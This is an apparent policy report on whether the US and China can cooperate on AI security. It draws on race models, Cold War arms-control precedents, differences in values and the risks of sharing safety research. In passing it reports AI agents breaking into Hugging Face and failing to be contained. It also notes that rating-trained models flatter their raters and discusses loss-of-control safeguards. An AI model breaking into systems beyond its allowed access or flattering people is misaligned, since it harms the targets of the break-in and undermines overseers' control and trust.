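At 1% the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If Southland tests, Northland gets 10 points by rushing and none by testing. If Southland rushes, Northland loses 20 points by rushing too and 50 by testing. Northland does better by rushing whatever Southland does. The same is true for Southland, so both rush and each loses 20 points. Both would prefer that they both test, but a promise to test isn't enough because each would gain by breaking it.

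At 3% they are in a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts. If Southland tests, Northland now does best by testing too, since even a successful rush isn't worth the danger. But if Southland rushes, Northland loses 60 points by rushing and 70 by testing. Northland should therefore test if it thinks Southland is more likely than not to test. At 2.5% it would need to be at least 75% sure, and at 3.5% only 25%. At 5% both countries test no matter what they expect of each other.

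The two games call for different kinds of agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, governments have to change the scores, for example by agreeing on a penalty for rushing. A 20-point penalty turns the 1% race into a stag hunt, where believable information about the other side's plans can be enough for both to cooperate. Countries that expect to deal with each other for many years may also hold back in a prisoner's dilemma, because cheating now would lose them the other's cooperation later. They are less likely to hold back if either expects one big breakthrough to settle the race.

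Real governments don't know the odds and may disagree about them. Suppose Northland puts the danger at 1% and Southland at 3%. Northland will rush. If Southland knows this, it will rush too, even though it thinks the result will be terrible. Rivals therefore have good reason to compare their evidence on the risks, even if they promise nothing. Comparing evidence wouldn't help if it persuaded the more cautious side that it had been worrying too much.

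Some experimental evidence suggests that people race in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and choices also depended on what the opponent had done before. Participants in an experiment risk much less than a president does, and a president has advisers, so the experiment is better evidence that the temptation exists than of how often a government would give in to it.

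### When safety knowledge makes things worse

Making a technology safer can raise the total risk. Suppose that engineers in the example cut the danger of each rush from 5% to 1%. At 5%, neither country rushed, so there was no risk of disaster. At 1%, both rush, and the total risk is about 2%. If the engineers cut the danger again, to 0.1%, both countries still rush, but the total risk falls to 0.2%. The first cut raised the risk because it made rushing attractive, but once both countries are rushing, further cuts lower it.

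Stafford and colleagues find the same effect in a fuller model, in which two states learn about a technology over time. In each period a state can wait, use a cautious version or use the most powerful version it knows how to build. Using the powerful version makes a state more likely to win the race, but also makes a disaster for both states more likely. A state that waits may learn to use the technology safely, but its rival may act first. A state scores 0 for winning, −1 for a disaster and somewhere in between for losing. They call the gap between winning and losing "enmity", since a state minds losing more if it fears the winner, and might mind very little if the winner is an ally.

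One worked example has a leading state, a lagging state and fairly low enmity (0.3) between them. If each use of the most powerful version carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster, both states always use it. Between about 17% and 20%, the lagging state finds it too risky and waits. Above about 20%, the leader waits too, and if the lagging state catches up, both use the cautious version. So an advance that lowers the risk from 21% to 16% makes a disaster more likely over the whole race. These figures assume that the states settle on the safest strategies available to them, and real states may do worse.

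This reversal happens only if the states are holding back from the most dangerous version because of its dangers, and the improvement is large enough to change their minds but too small to make the technology nearly safe. It is more likely when enmity is low, because states that don't much mind losing are the ones holding back. Bitter rivals may already be using the dangerous version, in which case any improvement reduces the risk. Stafford and colleagues also find that more enmity never makes the race safer, so the reversal is not a reason for states to stay enemies.

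Two rivals should consider how the other will use what it learns. Stafford and colleagues noted in 2022 that major military powers had refrained from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons, partly because they feared horrific mistakes. A modest advance in reliability might lead them to deploy such weapons. By contrast, companies already sell powerful AI models to the public, so research that makes those models harder to misuse is much more likely to lower the total risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest that in some cases researchers should wait to share an advance until it makes a large difference, or work on making a less powerful version safe so that states choose that one instead.

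### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar choice during the Cold War. A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a secret code. According to RAND, the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union to reduce the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch. American officials seem to have passed on mainly the idea and general principles, which Soviet engineers could develop for themselves. Nobody has launched a nuclear weapon without permission since, but Soviet leaders had always wanted tight control over their generals, so it's hard to say how much the American help contributed.

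RAND also describes two cases, China and Pakistan, in which the United States didn't share the locks. American experts had little history of contact with experts in either country, which made cooperation harder even when circumstances favoured it. American officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to readiness for use once it had better locks. Stafford and colleagues describe this effect, which worried policymakers long before anyone applied it to AI.

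AI safety methods are harder to separate from the rest of the technology than the code lock on a bomb is. The lock makes the bomb harder to misuse without making it more powerful, but some AI safety methods also make models more useful. AI also has no equivalent of the lock. Engineers can test whether a bomb can be set off without its code, but they can't yet prove that a model will refuse every dangerous request, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

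### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took many hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which opened on 30 August and used a pair of teletype machines. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, the first American message was a sentence about a quick brown fox, which tested every letter on the keyboard.

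Washington and Moscow first made serious use of their hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when they backed opposite sides and exchanged twenty messages. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, finds that President Lyndon Johnson used it to reassure the Soviets that he was trying to restrain Israel. But the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, also used it to threaten military action, and Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, argue that Moscow used the hotline far more broadly than its designers intended. Henry Kissinger later used it to pressure Moscow during the India-Pakistan war of 1971. Miller judges that a hotline is worth having as insurance, though leaders can use it to make a crisis worse or not use it at all.

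In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union added an agreement on nuclear accidents, which listed some of the events they would report over the hotline. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) explains that a malfunction, a misread incident or an unauthorised act might otherwise start a war. An AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing would serve much the same purpose, but it would be harder to use. When Johnson and Kosygin used the hotline in 1967, they commanded the forces they were writing about. If an AI system causes damage abroad, the people who understand it may work for a company, and they may need days to establish what it did. A fast line to Beijing would be little help to a president with no reliable information to send. Xiao calls this problem an "expertise-authority gap" and proposes starting with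 contact points in the relevant agencies.

### Incidents at sea

In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after making several close passes of an American aircraft carrier. The two navies' ships also deliberately bumped each other and pretended to attack. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 banned simulated attacks, required ships to keep a safe distance and set out how they should signal. It also required notice of dangerous activities, usually three to five days ahead, and a yearly meeting to discuss complaints, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

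The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement seems to have worked well. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, reports that incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years. In 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during that year's Arab-Israeli war without a serious incident. The agreement was not the only cause, since relations had also improved in the early 1970s.

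The agreement's survival after relations worsened is better evidence. In 1980, months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, some American officials wanted to postpone the annual meeting. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts how a Pentagon lawyer persuaded them to go because the meeting was the place to raise new Soviet violations. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the more lavish entertainment. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Soviet navy harassed ships searching for the wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement and the harassment stopped, according to Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*. American and Russian officers were still holding the annual meetings in 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

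Governments could copy the regular meetings of experts and the narrow list of complaints, but the rest will be harder. A captain can see and photograph a ship that comes too close, while the victim of a computer break-in may never learn who or what was responsible. Both superpowers also wanted their navies to sail freely, but Pedrozo notes that Washington and Beijing disagree about what warships may do near China's coast. He opposed a similar agreement with China partly because civilian patrol boats and fishing vessels did most of the harassing of American ships, and a deal between navies wouldn't cover them. An agreement on AI security would face a similar problem, because some hackers work for a state that can disown them.

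These precedents also make cooperation between rivals look more successful than it has been, because people seldom cite the proposals that failed. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes two of the less successful efforts. In 1955, President Eisenhower offered to let American and Soviet planes fly over each other's territory, and Moscow rejected the idea within two weeks. A pause in nuclear tests began in 1958, after both sides had hurried to finish tests before it started, and it collapsed in 1961.

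### Is a lead better protection?

Many American officials think that staying ahead of China protects the United States better than any agreement could. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes this view but explains the reasoning behind it. In this view, the stronger country can get what it wants without fighting and the weaker one would be foolish to attack, so slowing down for safety checks looks dangerous in itself. Seth reported that Bessent also believes China is willing to discuss AI only because the United States is ahead. If he is right, a lead also helps bring about cooperation. It could also give American developers time to test their systems without being overtaken, if they use it for that.

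But a lead in AI doesn't prevent a rival's accident. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a dangerous system, having a system six months more advanced would do little to protect Americans. Brundage and Werner argue that export controls have slowed China, but that it will eventually have very powerful AI anyway, even if American AI is still better. Americans will then depend to some extent on Chinese precautions, whether or not the two governments have discussed them.

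The shared risk also depends on how far behind the trailing state is. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a state that is hopelessly behind tends to give up, and the risk is often at its lowest. The danger comes from a state that is behind, badly wants to win and still has a fair chance if it cuts corners. If it then draws level, it may become more careful, because it can compete with a safer system. China looks closer to the dangerous case than to the hopeless one, since its chip output is a small fraction of Nvidia's but its models are close behind the American ones. It is unclear whether tighter controls would widen the gap in models enough to discourage Chinese developers or would make them more desperate.

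Even people who mainly want to stay ahead have a reason to talk. Jeannette Chu, a former export-control officer at the US embassy in Beijing, said in July 2026 that Washington can learn from dialogue where Chinese AI is going and what has failed there. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) also quotes her asking whether Americans want to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese officials can read these remarks too, which gives them a reason to say as little as possible about their own failures.

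## How much do differences in values matter?

Two governments can fear the same AI accident and still disagree about how much power a state should have over its people. This disagreement may prevent them from settling on common rules. Even if a democracy could reach a workable agreement with a repressive government, it might be morally wrong to sign it.

### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reasons

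In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), the American philosopher John Rawls asked how people in one country with opposed religions and moralities could live under the same constitution for generations. He answered that each group could support the same political principles for its own reasons. A Catholic might defend religious freedom because of what the Church teaches about human dignity, while a follower of John Stuart Mill might defend it because they believe people should choose how to live.

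Writers on AI often use "overlapping consensus" for any agreement that countries accept for different reasons, but Rawls used it only for agreements in which people think the shared principle is morally right, so they would keep to it even if they became strong enough to ignore it. He called an arrangement that each side keeps only while it serves its interests a *modus vivendi*, and his example was a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants had no overlapping consensus on toleration, because both thought a ruler should suppress false doctrine.

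By this standard, the promise that Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen is a modus vivendi at best. But an agreement that rests on self-interest can still survive a shift in power. A government keeps people in charge of its nuclear weapons mainly because it fears losing control of them, and it would fear that just as much with twice as many missiles as its rival. A promise between two governments not to let their AI agents attack the other's power grid would be more fragile, since it depends on both sides fearing retaliation. Whatever the motives behind a proposed rule, a useful question is whether each government would keep it after pulling far ahead of the other.

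The legal scholar Cass Sunstein requires less agreement than Rawls does. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes how people in a legal dispute can agree on a result, and on a narrow explanation of it, without agreeing on fundamental principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. A well-known international example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain, who worked on UNESCO's study of its foundations, reported that people with opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights on condition that nobody asked them why.

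In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues apply both ideas to relations between East Asia and the West. They think misunderstanding damages trust more than people suppose, and that real disagreement damages it less. For instance, Western journalists often described China's social credit system as a single score for every citizen, when it was a patchwork of schemes. They also note that the Beijing AI Principles of 2019 call for respect for human privacy, dignity, freedom and rights, much as Western AI principles do.

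One objection is that rules acceptable to everyone may be too minimal to mean anything. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a rule with several independent justifications is stronger than a rule with one. That seems right if each party believes its own justification. But one of their examples of agreement without shared ethics is the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a better precedent for rivals, since both the United States and the Soviet Union backed it. The Beijing principles are also weak evidence. A research institute published them while the authorities in Xinjiang were holding huge numbers of Uyghurs in camps, so the word "freedom" in a Chinese document may commit the government to very little.

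Sunstein's method avoids this trap because it starts from specific decisions. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommends it for two groups of AI policy researchers, one worried about present harms such as biased algorithms and the other about much more powerful future systems. Stix and Maas think the method suits cases where a disagreement won't end soon and a decision can't wait. They also warn that an agreement may break down when an unexpected case comes up, that it may cut short a debate that would have produced a better policy, and that careless drafting may leave only a vague principle.

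These weaknesses are probably worse between rival governments, which spy on each other and can't resolve a dispute at the next conference. Under the Shenzhen pledge, humans must take part in major military decisions. Suppose an AI system proposes fifty targets and an officer has ten seconds to approve each one. An American official who wants to prevent accidental escalation might object that the officer has no time to check the targets. A Chinese official who mainly wants the army to obey the Communist Party might be satisfied, because an officer gave the order. Both readings would fit the pledge, because the two governments never agreed on its purpose. A more specific rule, such as a minimum review time, would prevent that dispute.

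### What American and Chinese documents have in common

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic search for common ground. In April 2024 the researchers collected 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They picked out 430 passages and labelled each by the risk or policy it dealt with. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic, and talked through where their judgments differed.

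| Agreement | Risks | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unreliable systems; too little information for users | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Bias; systems that fail in unusual conditions; unexplainable decisions; weak cybersecurity; dangerous abilities | Testing models; attacking them to find flaws; outside audits; registration; labelling AI content |
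| Weak | Privacy | Legal liability; disclosure; risk assessments; limits on data or compute; trial schemes |

The strongest agreement on risks was about ordinary product quality, which matters less for AI security than weapons or loss of control. The weak agreement on privacy is some evidence against ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues' view that people exaggerate the difference over privacy. It isn't decisive, because Siddiqui and colleagues left out China's general privacy law, which isn't specific to AI.

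Even when Chinese and American documents named the same danger, such as chemical weapons, they approached it differently. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals under the heading "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. Under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, the question was how much more a model would help a weapon-maker than the internet already did. A model that refuses to name the ingredients of a nerve agent could pass the Chinese kind of test but still fail the American kind if it helps a user fix laboratory equipment.

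The study has some clear limits. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents, many of them from Biden's order, which is no longer in force. Nearly half of the Chinese passages came from companies, so the comparison partly reflects what firms such as Alibaba and Tencent chose to publish. The researchers also didn't measure how consistently different readers would label the same text. But they sensibly excluded international declarations, in which governments tend to sound more agreeable than they do at home.

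### What "security" covers

Chinese officials have paid more attention to catastrophic risks since 2024. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, examine version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, released this version in September 2025. Its drafters warn that terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI systems, and recommend keeping such knowledge out of training data. They also propose "circuit breakers" for extreme cases where people are losing control of a system.

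Sheehan and Singer think the framework was written mainly for a Chinese audience, although it came with an official English translation. The regulator released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the UN meetings a week later, and standards bodies had already begun turning the first version into detailed technical rules. This makes it more credible that the concern is sincere and not meant to impress foreigners, though it doesn't show how much priority the party gives it.

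The same framework covers political speech. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote that the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, according to the state newspaper China Daily. Few Western officials would object to protecting humanity's survival, but Chinese officials also use "social stability" to justify preventing protests. Loss of control over AI is also a political issue, because the Communist Party expects to be among the humans who keep control.

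Political content matters most in the rules that companies have to deal with. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from China's State Administration for Market Regulation for services such as chatbots, took effect in November 2025. It is formally voluntary, but officials use it when they register services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. It builds on a technical document from February 2024, which lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. That document also mentioned chemical and biological weapons, according to Siddiqui and colleagues, but a later draft dropped them.

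Under the standard, developers must reject any data source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks, so a model could give 100 bad answers in a test of 1,000 questions and still pass. That may be tolerable for insults or advertising, especially as companies can filter a model's answers before users see them. It would be far too lax for questions about weapons, where a single useful answer could be enough to enable serious harm.

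Western texts on the most serious AI risks mostly leave out political opinions. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. A California law of the same year covers events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

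The difference between the United States and China isn't absolute, because the American government also judges language models by their political content. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were free of what he considered ideological bias, and American government testers later checked how often DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese official narratives. But the order applies only to government purchases. An American can still ask a chatbot to criticise the president, while a Chinese company that lets its chatbot criticise Xi risks losing its permission to operate.

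The safest course for negotiators is to name the specific harm and avoid the word "security". If two governments promised to "share information about AI security threats", Beijing could reasonably ask for details of a foreign website that helps Chinese users get around censorship. A promise to compare tests of whether AI models help people make nerve agents would not justify that request.

Censorship also makes accident warnings less reliable. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about what turned out to be a new coronavirus. An engineer in a Chinese laboratory who sees an AI system behaving dangerously may expect similar treatment for reporting it. American companies hide failures too, but former employees, journalists and courts have a better chance of exposing them.

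### Surveillance in Xinjiang and abroad

The moral doubt is harder to answer with careful drafting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, Rawls argued in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) that liberal countries should treat some undemocratic ones as equals. To qualify, a country must be peaceful, consult all groups in its society and protect a short list of rights, including some freedom of conscience. A government that violates these rights may face sanctions or, in grave cases, intervention.

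China's government would almost certainly fail this test because of Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of the country's Uyghurs live. In *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch analysed the code of a phone app that police there used to send data to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a central database. Officers had to record details as small as the colour of a person's car and investigate 36 types of people, including those who rarely spoke to their neighbours or often avoided using the front door.

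In November 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked government papers that connect the platform to mass detention. According to the papers, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two-thirds, to the camps.

The UN's human rights office concluded in August 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. China's government says the camps were vocational training centres that helped prevent terrorism, and that all the trainees had left by the end of 2019. Independent investigators can't travel freely in the region, so the evidence is much stronger for 2017 to 2019 than for the years since.

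Little of this required advanced AI. The platform seemed to follow simple rules, such as flagging anyone who drove a car registered to somebody else, and it relied on large numbers of police to visit homes and type in residents' answers. Current models could read messages and transcribe phone calls for a whole province, so a partner's future use of AI could be considerably worse than its record.

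Chinese companies also sell surveillance systems abroad. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import such systems from China, especially in years of unrest. They found no similar pattern in AI imports from the United States. The timing suggests that governments bought the systems to control protests, though it doesn't show that Beijing encouraged the purchases.

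Democracies as well as dictatorships want AI surveillance technology. Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) found that about half of advanced democracies used some form of it. The study found technology from Chinese companies in 63 countries and from American companies in 32. These counts include systems for purposes such as traffic management and border control, so they measure how far the technology has spread, not how many governments abuse it.

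### How cooperation could help repression

The most obvious way to help a repressive government is to supply the technology it uses. In November 2020 the New York Times reported that a computing centre in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, analysed police surveillance footage with Intel and Nvidia chips. Both companies said they hadn't known of any misuse. An agreement on AI security needn't involve selling chips, but some safety methods could help censors. A technique that reliably stops a model from explaining how to make sarin could also stop it from discussing the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Tools that spot users with dangerous intentions could also find dissidents. Tests for weapons knowledge and early warnings of accidents carry much less of this risk.

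Cooperation can also make a government's methods look respectable, even if it provides no technical help. The organisations that drafted China's chatbot standard include DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, which foreign experts might be glad to work with. They also include a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and the voice-recognition company iFlytek, which the United States blacklisted in 2019 over abuses in Xinjiang. A joint standard could let the institute and iFlytek advertise Western approval.

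The UN convention on cybercrime shows how differences in values can matter in a treaty. Russia proposed it, and the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. Its members must help each other collect electronic evidence of any serious crime, meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Human rights groups objected that some governments punish criticism with sentences that long. A member can refuse a request if it has strong grounds to think the purpose is political persecution, but this safeguard only works if the member recognizes that purpose.

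The easiest way for a government to become complicit in another state's abuses is to stay silent about them. In June 2020 Axios asked Trump why he hadn't yet imposed sanctions on Chinese officials over the detention camps in Xinjiang. "Well, we were in the middle of a trade deal," he replied. His administration imposed the sanctions the next month. In November 2023 the Biden administration removed a Chinese police forensics institute from its export blacklist to get Beijing's help against fentanyl. The US had listed the institute in 2020 for its part in abuses in Xinjiang. Fentanyl was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year, so the concession may have been defensible, but it shows that a democracy will sometimes give up a human-rights measure to get help with security.

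### Can a democracy cooperate and still object?

Supporters of cooperation can answer much of the objection to working with states that hold different values by keeping agreements narrow. Two governments that agree only to warn each other about runaway AI systems don't have to exchange surveillance tools or praise each other's laws. The nuclear hotline didn't make the United States responsible for Soviet prison camps. A narrow agreement also makes it easier to see whether officials are making concessions elsewhere to protect it.

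Officials may still avoid criticizing another state for fear of losing even a small agreement with it. The Cold War suggests that this fear is sometimes exaggerated. On 30 May 1988 President Reagan met Soviet dissidents at the American ambassador's residence in Moscow. Two days later he and Mikhail Gorbachev exchanged the documents that brought the 1987 missile treaty into force. Gorbachev disliked the meeting but wanted the treaty. He was also a reformer who had begun releasing political prisoners, and a less secure or more hostile leader might have reacted differently.

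Another answer is to attach human-rights conditions to cooperation. In 1975 the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act, in which 35 countries accepted Europe's borders and promised to respect human rights. Many Western critics thought the Soviet Union had gained recognition of its conquests in return for promises it would ignore. Soviet dissidents then formed a group in Moscow to monitor compliance, and similar groups appeared in Eastern Europe. The political scientist Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the human-rights commitments contributed to the end of communist rule. By 1982, however, arrests and exile had forced the Moscow group to disband.

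Human rights conditions would be difficult to get from Beijing in an agreement on AI security. Moscow was willing to make concessions on human rights because it wanted the West to accept its borders. If Beijing thinks that warnings about accidents benefit both sides equally, it has no reason to make similar concessions to get them. Insisting on a promise about Xinjiang could then mean getting neither the promise nor the warnings. Conditions make more sense when a democracy is supplying something valuable, such as chips or research funding, because it can stop the supply.

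People who live under a repressive government have their own stake in talks on AI security. If a Chinese power company's AI system fails, Chinese homes will probably lose electricity first, and Uyghurs are no better protected from an engineered virus than anyone else. People in China can't vote for stricter safety rules, so foreign pressure and knowledge may matter more to them than to Americans. This is a good reason to share methods that prevent accidents, but not to help the police. Nobody can freely ask Uyghurs in Xinjiang what cooperation they would accept.

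### When "values" become a reason to exclude

Chinese officials say that Western governments invoke values to hold other countries back. China's government opposed "drawing ideological lines" or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. The complaint serves Beijing's interests, but some American behaviour has supported it. In 2019 Kiron Skinner, then the State Department's director of policy planning, described the contest with China as a fight with "a really different civilization". She added that the United States had never before faced a great-power competitor that was "not Caucasian". ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also heard from researchers who knew of workshops on Chinese AI that had excluded Chinese participants.

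Many poorer countries also complain that richer ones write the rules for everybody. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body looked at seven major international initiatives on AI governance and found that only seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none. Being a democracy doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed unrestricted access to American AI chips for 18 allies and partners and limits for most other countries, including India, Brazil and even Poland, which belongs to both NATO and the EU. The Trump administration dropped the plan that May.

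Beijing practises exclusion as well. It keeps Taiwan out of UN bodies, even though the island is important to the supply of AI chips. It also defends its treatment of the Uyghurs as an internal matter, and many governments in the Global South have sided with it. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating the report on Xinjiang. Indonesia, Pakistan and Senegal were among the 19. Some of these governments distrust Western motives, and some depend on Chinese loans and trade. But Uyghurs are not Westerners, and their complaint about the camps doesn't depend on Western values.

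One sign that a government means what it says about values is that it applies them to its friends. American officials who cite surveillance as a reason to keep chips from China would be more convincing if they also asked whether the Gulf monarchies that buy these chips might use them for surveillance.

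## What can rivals share without strengthening each other?

A government cooperating with a rival on AI security still has to choose what to share. If American engineers found a reliable way to stop a model from helping terrorists, explaining it to Chinese developers would make Americans safer. It might also help those developers sell a better product, or give the Chinese army a model it could trust in combat.

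### Why safety work is often dual-use

The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model and pick the better one. Engineers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. If people prefer refusals to explanations of how to make nerve gas, the model learns to refuse those requests, and it also learns to give correct answers that do what the user asked if people prefer those.

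*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as a technique that improves safety and performance together. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. A country short of chips would value any method that makes a small model as useful as a much bigger one. RAND has a different worry, that the technique works for any set of values. If raters mark down criticism of the Communist Party, the model will learn to avoid criticizing it.

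Explaining the basic technique to China now would reveal nothing new, because OpenAI and others published it years ago and Chinese developers use it. The unpublished refinements are more sensitive. For example, models trained on human ratings tend to flatter the people who rate them. If a laboratory had fixed this problem, explaining how could help a rival build a more honest model, but it would also make that model more useful.

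RAND describes two less direct ways that sharing can strengthen a rival. Hacking tasks that test how well a model can break into computers can also be used to train a model to do so. Research into how models work internally, done mainly to check whether they are safe, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs. Those designs are no safer, and they help developers with few chips the most.

One reply is that China's researchers will find most of these things out for themselves. In January 2025 RAND partly accepted this, but argued that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. By October 2026 the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3% on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Secrecy has evidently not kept China far behind,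 though an American official could answer that a narrow lead makes each remaining secret more valuable.

### Four risks and four kinds of work

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish four risks in joint safety research. It might advance AI's abilities everywhere, including dangerous ones. It might help the rival in particular. It might expose secrets outside AI, since researchers need to know a power grid's weak points to estimate how much damage AI hackers could do to it. It might also let a partner do harm directly, for example by hiding a backdoor that gives it secret access to software the two sides build together.

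They consider these risks in four areas. Verification research is the search for ways to check claims about AI, such as how much compute a developer used. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure means shared tools, from testing software to computer clusters. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
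|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols carry the least risk because they mostly record what both sides already know, although countries sometimes push for standards that favour their own companies. Verification research is somewhat riskier. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also see its security systems, and a partner who helps design the checks could build in a way to cheat them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find the flaws. Infrastructure is harder to make safe because a cluster that runs safety experiments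 can also train a dangerous model. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification research and protocols are the most suitable areas for cooperation, but they don't advise governments to avoid the other two.

The scores are judgements, since nobody tracked what a rival gained from a past project. All 22 authors work at Western institutions, and Chinese experts might well see foreign inspectors as a bigger threat. Bucknall and colleagues also leave the benefits of each area for later research, so a protocol could score well because it is too vague to reveal anything.

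The areas are also broad. Evaluations, for example, include both tests for biased answers and tests for expertise in nerve agents, and the difference in risk between those is surely greater than any in the table. Specific proposals are easier to judge, and three of them show how quickly the risk rises.

### A procedure for reporting incidents

A shared procedure for reporting AI incidents reveals very little in itself. Governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be, what a report contains and who receives it. RAND considers this safer than cooperating on technical work, and thinks the United States could learn from it. When RAND published its commentary, all three of China's regulations on AI systems already required some form of incident reporting.

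The incident reports themselves reveal more. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes how 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Suppose the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead. In a useful warning, the US would tell a Chinese contact point when the attack began, what traces to look for and that nobody had ordered it. The US wouldn't need to explain how OpenAI trained the agents, but the warning would confirm that OpenAI had agents capable of the attack and had failed to contain them. If the warning also described how the agents got in, Chinese intelligence could use the same software flaw against other targets.

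The United States could limit that exposure by sending the traces immediately and withholding the method until companies had fixed the flaw. It could also send the warning to a technical agency, but it could not know who else read it.

Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes an even more cautious start, which he calls "selective sharing". The two governments would begin with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, without first settling detailed disclosure rules. They would learn little from each other at that stage. The main benefit would be that officials knew whom to call and had practised doing it. According to Lim and Kok, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Lim and Kok also point out that the proposal leaves out private companies, which is a serious gap. A developer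 will often be the first to know about an accident and may keep quiet unless its government requires a report.

### A general method for testing models

Sharing a testing method reveals how a government runs its tests, and publishing the method reveals this to everyone. Some governments already publish theirs. Britain's AI Security Institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, and a Singaporean foundation does the same with a tool called Project Moonshot.

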